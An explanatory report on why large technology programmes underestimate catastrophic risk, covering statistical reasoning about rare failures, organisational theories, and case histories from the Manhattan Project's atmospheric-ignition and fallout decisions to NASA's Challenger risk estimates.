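# Why large technology programmes underestimate catastrophic risk

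## What it means to underestimate a catastrophic risk

Nuclear reactors, crewed spacecraft and nuclear weapons can all fail in ways that kill many people at once. The governments and companies that build them must judge how likely a failure is, usually before anyone has seen one. In several well-documented programmes, the people in charge estimated a far lower chance of failure than their own engineers did, or than later evidence supported. In 1978 and 1984, the organisational sociologists Barry Turner and Charles Perrow published the founding books of research on why this happens. Safety engineers have also contributed, as have scholars of public works, who found that cost forecasts tend to be too low as well.

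### Definitions

In this report, catastrophic risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people, destroys a programme's central system and its crew, or does irreversible harm. The loss of one spacecraft and the contamination of a province both qualify, so a probability means little unless it specifies the event and the unit, such as a flight, a reactor-year or the life of a programme. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) uses the narrower term "global catastrophic risk" for hazards that would ruin or end humanity as a whole, which are far more severe than most historical accidents.

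Leaders underestimate a catastrophic risk when they state a probability well below what the evidence available at the time supported, or act as if the probability were that low. The definition includes actions because leaders often write no number down. For example, a manager who approves a crewed launch with no means of escape acts as if the chance of needing one were tiny, and an outsider can compare that implied probability with the evidence the manager had.

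Whether an accident happens does not settle whether a programme underestimated its risk. An accident with a true chance of 1 in 100 happens on average once in a hundred tries, even to people who estimated that chance correctly. A programme that claims an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 when the true risk is 1 in 10 has underestimated it, even though it has a 59 per cent chance of running for five years without an accident. Turner warned against judging decision-makers "too harshly in the light of the knowledge that hindsight gives us", in a passage reprinted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*.

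An organisational cause is a feature of structure, incentives, reporting lines or shared belief that would mislead competent and honest people in the same jobs. One test is whether equally able and honest managers would have made the same low estimate. If so, dismissing the original managers will not correct it. Nathan and Hyams place such causes between the psychology of individuals and the wider society and economy. Wider pressures such as national rivalry or budget cuts still usually affect technical decisions through the organisation.

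### Judging an estimate without hindsight

People at the time could check a risk estimate in several ways, most simply by asking what others with the same data believed. A dissenting engineer may be too pessimistic, but when two groups' estimates in one programme differ by a factor of a thousand, at least one is badly wrong. A leader who knows of the gap has reason to find out which.

Experience with similar systems gives a second check. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) make this point about tunnels and railways in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. They concede that nobody can foresee which geological or safety problem will strike a given project, but argue that the record of other projects shows how likely some such problem is. A forecast that makes no allowance for such problems is therefore too low from the start.

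Small failures are a better test of a risk estimate because they happen sooner. A model that estimates the probability of a rare disaster often does the same for lesser accidents, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking those estimates against observation. Suppose an analysis predicts one reactor meltdown per million years of operation and, on the same assumptions, one serious coolant leak per hundred years. If leaks then occur every year or two, there is reason to doubt the analysis long before any meltdown.

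### What a run of successes proves

Leaders often base their confidence on a clean record. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Before NASA lost *Challenger* on the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, its engineers put *p* at roughly 1 in 100 and its managers at roughly 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights is 0.79 at the higher risk and 0.9998 at the lower. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, which measures how strongly the record favours the managers' figure.

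A person who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would therefore be only 56 per cent confident in the lower one after 24 successes. But a loss on flight 25 is a thousand times more likely under the higher figure, and the whole record of 24 successes and one loss favours that figure by nearly 800 to 1. Even someone who had started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the lower figure would end close to even odds.

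If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of failure per trial is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the risk *p* at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small. Twenty-four safe flights are therefore consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 8. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone, a programme would need some 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

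*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring safety from the absence of disaster "logically invalid". That is slightly too strong, since every safe flight is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than people take it to be. Flights also differ, so earlier ones provide less evidence about a launch in colder weather or with a heavier load. And a simple count of successes leaves out how each flight went. A vehicle that returns with a half-burned seal counts as a success, though an engineer would see the damage as a warning.

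Twenty-four safe flights are consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000, so none of this shows that the risk is high. But the flight record can't establish so low a figure. In practice, anyone who asserts it needs an engineering argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Engineering arguments can contain mistakes, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake may matter more than the answer. Ord and colleagues put this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

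P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). The real risk is that figure times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Their example starts with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

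One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often scientific papers contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and retraction catches only conspicuous errors. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake and the sums are simple.

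An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The yield prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 failed because of its model. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the device yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to put the yearly chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, far higher than the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. It relied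 on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been present to observe the opposite. Their corrected calculation gave an even smaller risk, but no one could have known beforehand that it would.

One objection is that a flawed argument might hide a lower risk just as easily as a higher one. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true for middling probabilities, but when the claimed figure is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. A second objection is that error is always possible, so every activity would be under suspicion. They reply that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the doubt, since all of them would have to fail together.

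The weakest term in the formula is P(X | not A), for which nobody has good numbers, as Ord and colleagues admit. If it is changed in the example from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion, barely above the original claim. The formula is therefore better for judging how far to trust a tiny estimate than for replacing it. The lesson is clearer for working programmes, because their arguments are rarely as solid as those in a physics paper. If a claim of 1 in 100,000 rests on an analysis with a one in ten chance of a serious flaw, and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000.

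### Rival explanations

Arithmetic can show that an estimate was too low. Why intelligent people adopted it is a separate question, and scholars disagree about the answer.

The most familiar explanation is that managers know the danger, weigh it against profit or schedule, and go ahead when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. Robert Kagan and John Scholz called such people "amoral calculators" in 1984. On this account, nobody privately underestimates the risk. The best-known evidence is from company papers on the Ford Pinto, which compared the cost of a redesign with a money value for the deaths it would prevent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed the wider evidence in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) and found it thin. She reports that an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and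 benefits in only two. The sample is small, and most such studies rely on what people said afterwards, but they give little reason to assume calculation by default.

Flyvbjerg attributes underestimates to deliberate misstatement meant to get projects approved. He and his colleagues compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 per cent of them, and the average overrun was 28 per cent across the sample and about 45 per cent for rail. Honest technical errors, they reason, should scatter around zero, and errors from inexperience or optimism should shrink as forecasters learn. Instead, the errors were mostly underestimates, and overruns were as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the beginning. They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners admitted that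 they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy superiors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying fits the data best, but concede that they have no final proof. Flyvbjerg's later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) still treats strategic misrepresentation as the likely main cause in large projects under political pressure, with honest cognitive bias probably contributing as well.

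It is doubtful how far the cost study's reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. Most projects overrun their budgets within years, and the overruns are measured, so forecasters who never correct their estimates appear to be deceiving people. A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance seldom happens, so honest forecasters could stay wrong about such risks for a whole career. Failure to learn, the cost study's main evidence of deception, is therefore not good evidence of it here. The motive for deception does still apply, because a programme that needs a legislature's money has the same reason to understate risk as to understate cost.

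Turner and Vaughan argue that the people in charge usually believe what they say. Turner studied public inquiries into British disasters and described an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict the accepted view of a hazard accumulate unnoticed. People miss these events because a more visible problem absorbs their attention, because they discount complaints from outsiders, because the relevant facts are scattered among departments, or because they are reluctant to fear the worst. Powerful organisations can also decide which hazards are officially recognised. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) applies the model to Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the Bhopal chemical leak. Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch also supports the view that managers were sincere, since it found that those whom investigators had accused of breaking rules had followed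 them. This is good evidence against a cover-up but weaker evidence against a gamble, since an organisation's rules may permit one.

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984 after the Three Mile Island accident, attributes major accidents to two properties of a system's design rather than to the people involved. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. When a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, and extra safety devices may only add complexity.

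Perrow's theory also implies that analysts underestimate risk when they multiply the failure probabilities of components whose failures are linked. They often do this, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result gives a false sense of control. Suppose a pump and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. If whatever disables the pump also disables the backup in one case out of ten, the true chance is 1 in 10,000.

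Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by pointing to organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers and credited the results to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and co-authors later named five hallmarks of such organisations, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. This work became known as high-reliability theory. If it is right, an organisation's practices can sometimes make a low estimate of risk correct.

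*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both of the theories in its title. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, so its record does not refute Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory partly circular. Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow puts nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet none has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record only weakly supports their objection, because by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the annual probability of one.

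### What would tell them apart

The accounts differ most sharply over what decision-makers believed in private, and then over the traces that each belief would leave.

| Explanation | Private belief | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious gambling | The risk is high but worth taking | Private notes with a higher figure than the public one; concealment; more caution when penalties rise |
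| Deliberate misstatement | The risk is higher than the funding request admits | Figures that drop before a vote or a contract; analysts who describe pressure to change them |
| Sincere shared belief | The risk is low | The same figure in private and in public; warnings that stopped below the top; leaders who expose themselves or their families to the hazard |
| Accidents built into the system | Each part is safe, so the whole is safe | A combination of failures that no analyst had listed; parts that met their specifications; similar accident rates under good and bad management |

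High-reliability theory predicts instead that operators of the same technology should have different accident rates, depending on their habits. Comparing two utilities with the same reactor design would be a fairer test of this than comparing an aircraft carrier with a chemical plant.

A memo recording a secret, higher estimate of the risk would nearly prove a gamble or a lie, but the absence of such a memo proves little, because people who deceive have good reason not to write the higher figure down. The explanation can also change over time within one programme. Someone may invent a figure to win a budget, and ten years later new staff may learn it in training and honestly believe it.

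Kroll and colleagues maintain that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* and did not act. This fits badly with Perrow's account, which relies on unforeseeable interactions. Perrow later moved towards their view, writing that the "vast majority" of disasters have organisational and social causes and that only a few are true system accidents.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that does not require a disaster to have occurred. When an organisation keeps revising its safety rules, an observer can record what preceded each revision. Revisions suggest learning if they follow new safety findings, and drift if they follow a competitor's moves.

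### The selection problem

Nearly all the evidence about these mechanisms comes from programmes that ended in disaster. Perrow called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine the systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not fail. An inquiry that finds schedule pressure, overruled engineers and unread memos has found conditions that may exist in most large programmes.

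If 90 per cent of all programmes overruled worried engineers at some point, and doing so had no effect on accidents, an investigator who studied five disasters would still have a 59 per cent chance of finding overruled engineers in all five. To learn whether the practice matters, the investigator would need to know how common it is among programmes that avoided disaster, but commissions with the power to demand documents seldom investigate those programmes. The transport study avoids most of this problem because its sample included the 14 per cent of projects that met or beat their forecasts, but no comparable sample exists for catastrophic risk.

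The bias also runs in the opposite direction. When a programme underestimates a risk but luck prevents an accident, no inquiry follows, so nobody can count that underestimate either. Nathan and Hyams note that people who judge risk by counting past events will give too little weight to outcomes that would leave no one alive to count them. Barkett and colleagues, who rely on three famous accidents, say their cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

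## The Manhattan Project and the question of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. People still use its name to describe the largest state technology programmes, and a US commission used it in 2024 to urge a similar programme for AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Three years before the first test, the project's physicists asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and they correctly concluded that it would not. The project handled radioactive fallout much less well, and in 1954 Los Alamos designers underestimated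 the power of a hydrogen bomb by more than half.

### Teller's question

Fission releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and fusion releases it by joining light ones. Fusion requires very high temperatures because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates Teller's long pursuit of the hydrogen bomb from that remark. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to review the physics of the fission bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history, reports that they spent much of their time on Teller's fusion idea instead. Teller then asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also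 ignite the nitrogen in the air.

Hans Bethe, who had worked out how stars burn hydrogen, did the calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller soon agreed. The physicist Robert Serber, who was also there, remembered it as a question "only for a few hours" in *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992). Bethe had been right, and both men were recalling events from half a century earlier, so they may have simplified the story. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory responsible for bomb research. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that experiments were needed. Teller later had Emil Konopinski, another of the Berkeley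 theorists, study the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

### What LA-602 calculated

The fullest account of the physics is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the first test. Its reasoning probably resembles that of the wartime calculations. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so LA-602 calculates and compares the two rates.

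To estimate the energy gain, they considered the reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into magnesium and a helium nucleus. This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit that physicists use for both energy and temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wherever they lacked data, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react and release the full 17.7 MeV. In one version of the calculation, they applied this assumption even to slow nuclei, which would in reality almost never overcome their electrical repulsion.

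On the loss side, the fast nuclei produced by fusion share their energy with electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The authors defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The fire could spread if the safety factor were below 1. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, which "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls disquieting, and reaches a low of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

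A margin of 1.6 would be thin protection for the whole planet if a bomb could produce such a temperature. But the particles released by fusion travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air of that radius to 10 MeV to sustain the reaction. According to "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", this would take the complete fission of some 1.5 million kilograms of material, compared with about one kilogram in the first test. In so large a volume, the escaping X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy, which would put the reaction out.

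Bethe (1946) published a simpler argument for general readers. A bomb's heavy casing and other inert parts absorb much of its heat, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees, roughly 100,000 times cooler than the temperature at which the safety factor is lowest. The centres of ordinary stars contain the same elements as air and water at about 20 million degrees, yet even their fastest reactions take millions of years. Bethe treated the evidence from stars as supplementary, because estimates of their temperature also rely on theory. It still provided a useful check that did not depend on the radiation calculation.

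Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less sure of themselves at the end of the report, where they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, though the physicists who used it did not learn why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen proved less likely to fuse than LA-602 had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a later computer calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory. It assumed an explosion of 375 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and nitrogen five times as reactive as LA-602 had allowed. The burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

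All of these measurements came after the first test. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the time of that test, because the conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wiescher and Langanke say that without data nobody could call ignition impossible, while Bethe maintained that there had never been any chance of it. The disagreement is partly about the word "impossible". A calculation that uses the worst value for every unknown quantity and still leaves a margin can rule out ignition without the true values, but only if the worst values were identified correctly.

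### The figure of three in a million

According to a popular story, the project's leaders accepted a chance of about three in a million that they would destroy the world. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after speaking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's telling, the threshold above which Compton would have stopped the project was "approximately three in one million", and calculation then put the chance slightly lower. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975 as the probability itself, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

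Such a threshold probably never existed. The Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The memoir gives no number. In it, Compton recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, which is a stricter condition than Buck's. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

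The three-in-a-million figure could not have come from the physics either. A safety factor is a ratio of two energy rates, and converting it to a probability requires an estimate of the chance that the calculation is wrong. No known wartime document contains such an estimate. If Compton did set the limit that Buck described, it was lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

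Bethe's wording grew firmer. According to Time magazine, he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it "simply impossible". Later experiments justified the change, but they can't show how certain anyone was entitled to be in 1945.

### Who knew and who could check

Serber recalled that Compton talked about the danger and that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Officials there kept noticing it and sending the question back to the physicists. No known record shows that anyone raised the question with President Roosevelt or President Truman, and there seems to have been no formal decision to accept the risk. The physicists satisfied themselves about the danger, and the work continued under Groves.

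In Germany the worry did reach the head of state. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a nuclear chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a star. The German programme faltered for other reasons, mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time.

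Before the first test, no outsider could check the American calculation, because the project was secret. Inside Los Alamos, however, scientists could criticise each other's work unusually freely. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the Army normally gave each working group only the information it needed. The scientists objected, and the Army let them talk openly within the laboratory in return for stricter isolation from the outside world. Anyone there who doubted Konopinski's work could therefore argue about it with Bethe or Fermi. In 1943 Groves appointed a committee of five to review the laboratory's research programme. Two of its members, John Van Vleck and Richard Tolman, were well qualified to judge the work but hardly independent of it, because by Serber's account they had taken part in the Berkeley discussions.

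Not everyone with access was fully reassured. James Conant, Groves's technical adviser, was so startled by the length of the flash from the first explosion that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, which people around him had been joking about minutes earlier. After the war the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test, objecting that any argument for running even a slight risk of so great a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. Bethe's public article appeared the same month, but LA-602 stayed secret until 1973, so for 27 years outsiders could read the reassurance without the full calculation.

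### Fallout at the Trinity test

Fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws up and the wind carries away, was a much more likely danger than a burning atmosphere. Yet the planners of the first test, code-named Trinity, concentrated on blast until the last few months. In June 1945 two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned the test director about radioactive material falling from the cloud. They suggested binding the soil around the bomb with concrete and oil to reduce the dust. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people had believed them, though nobody had dared to ignore them completely.

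James Nolan, one of the project's doctors, presented Groves with a plan for monitoring and evacuation. Groves, who feared that information would leak, asked whether Nolan was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers, but then relented. The Army sent out radiation monitors and stationed about 160 soldiers with vehicles north of the site in case nearby communities had to leave. It did not tell the residents anything because it wanted to preserve secrecy.

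The schedule left little room for caution because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Jack Hubbard, the project's chief meteorologist, had favoured a later date. Thunderstorms delayed the test by an hour and a half, and the bomb exploded at 5.29 a.m. on 16 July. About 20 miles to the north-east, monitors measured radiation of 15 to 20 roentgens an hour, enough to deliver a dangerous dose within a day if it had not decayed quickly. They later found an elderly couple and their grandson living about a mile from that spot, in a house the Army's surveys had missed. The Army evacuated no one and told the press that an ammunition store had blown up.

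Five days later the project's medical chief, Stafford Warren, wrote to Groves that the dust was potentially "a very serious hazard" over a band nearly 90 miles long. Warren thought the site was too small for another such test and wanted one where nobody lived within 150 miles. This is strong evidence that the project underestimated the risk, because its own staff had identified the hazard beforehand and its chief doctor judged the precautions inadequate within a week. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, among people living in New Mexico at the time.

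Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist outside the project, detected fallout from the Trinity test by accident. After customers complained of fogged X-ray film, he traced the damage to radioactive cardboard from a mill in Indiana, about 1,000 miles from the test site.

### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test whose designers neglected lithium-7, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of about 6. The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. Roughly 40 per cent of the lithium was the light isotope lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. A fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, releasing another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium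 around the fuel, whose fission produced most of the fallout.

The error in the yield was only part of the failure, since even a 6-megaton explosion would have spread dangerous fallout. The night before the test, forecasters reported that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap Atoll to safety in 1946 before tests of bombs hundreds of times weaker, but it left them at home in 1954. Fallout reached about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The accident also exposed the programme to public view. *Experiment in Annihilation*, which cites 1954 press reports of an expected 4 to 6 megatons, says the explosion "blasted the lid of secrecy" from the hydrogen bomb tests.

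LA-602 set an unmeasured reaction at its maximum, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo in effect set one close to zero. The low value was a reasonable way to avoid promising the military too powerful a weapon, but when used to decide how far away people had to be, it erred towards placing them too close.

The two risks also threatened different people. A burning atmosphere would have killed everyone, including the physicists and their families, whereas fallout landed on ranchers and islanders who had no part in the decision. Acting on the fallout warnings would also have meant delaying the programme or telling the public something, while accepting Bethe's answer about the atmosphere required neither. Secrecy and haste did not prevent a correct estimate of the ignition risk, which counts against any theory that they always produce error. But no one can know whether the project would have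 stopped if Bethe's calculation had come out the other way.

### How the purpose changed

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. However, the notes from Serber's introductory lectures at Los Alamos in April 1943 state the project's purpose only as "to produce a practical military weapon". A laboratory could go on pursuing that purpose whether or not Germany had a bomb programme.

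By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he heard the news, and left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience before the bombs fell. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that Groves had remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this 40 years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He thought the most common reason was scientific curiosity, and that others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

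After Germany surrendered in May 1945, opposition grew at the Chicago laboratory, where most of the work was finished. In June a committee of seven chaired by the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of international observers. Compton forwarded it to the War Department but objected in a note that it left out the lives that using the bomb might save. Days later a scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

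The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme, then organised a petition to Truman. Seventy people signed the final version, dated the day after Trinity, asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Teller declined to sign, replying that combat use might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. Compton sent the petition to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves, and Groves held it until 1 August. By then the order to bomb had been in force for a week. Truman, who was still abroad, never saw the petition.

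Groves's superiors discussed a Japanese naval base as a target for the bomb in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". The programme had also cost $2 billion that Congress had never openly debated, and the historian Richard Rhodes writes in an introduction to Serber's book that Groves and others believed only using the bomb could justify the expense. But there is no record of a meeting at which the project's leaders asked whether the work should continue now that Germany could not build a bomb.

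## NASA from Challenger to Artemis

NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011. The crew rode in an orbiter attached to a large fuel tank, with a solid-fuel booster rocket on either side. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint in *Challenger*'s right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked people across the programme how likely they had thought it was that a shuttle would be lost.

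Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000 for the engines, the same figure they gave for the whole shuttle, and the Johnson Space Center used that number for the boosters. A vehicle can be as safe as one of its parts only if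 nothing else on it can fail, so it is unlikely that anyone reached the overall figure by adding up the risks.

### Where the low figure came from

NASA calculated such risks during the Apollo programme, according to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, which relies largely on a 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch. An analysis put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator felt that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo's head of reliability and safety concluded that "statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk.

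Apollo then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts and lost nobody in space. If the true success rate had been 5 per cent, a record that good would occur about once in ten million times. NASA's managers therefore had some reason to distrust the method. Part of the improvement came from engineers redesigning the spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. But the managers stopped calculating risk altogether instead of looking for the faulty assumptions. Jones, who works at NASA, considers this the root cause of both shuttle losses, because the designers never had to face the risk of putting the crew beside the rockets with no means of escape.

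Congress had funded Apollo generously, but the shuttle was unpopular and often close to cancellation. To win political support, NASA promised that the shuttle would fly often, launch all of the country's satellites and pay for itself. NASA's safety work mostly listed hazards and parts whose failure would be fatal, and gave few probabilities. After the accident, auditors from the National Academies noted that NASA's handbook defined risk as "the chance (qualitative)" of a loss.

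NASA did need to quantify one risk, the chance that a shuttle launch accident would scatter the plutonium powering Galileo, a probe it planned to send to Jupiter. According to Jones, the first study found that boosters of this kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA instead "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". They thought the rate was about 1 in 100, based on the record. The Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis, which gave 1 in 100,000.

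Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman accepted that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that special care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The shuttle flew with two boosters, which doubled the risk per launch.

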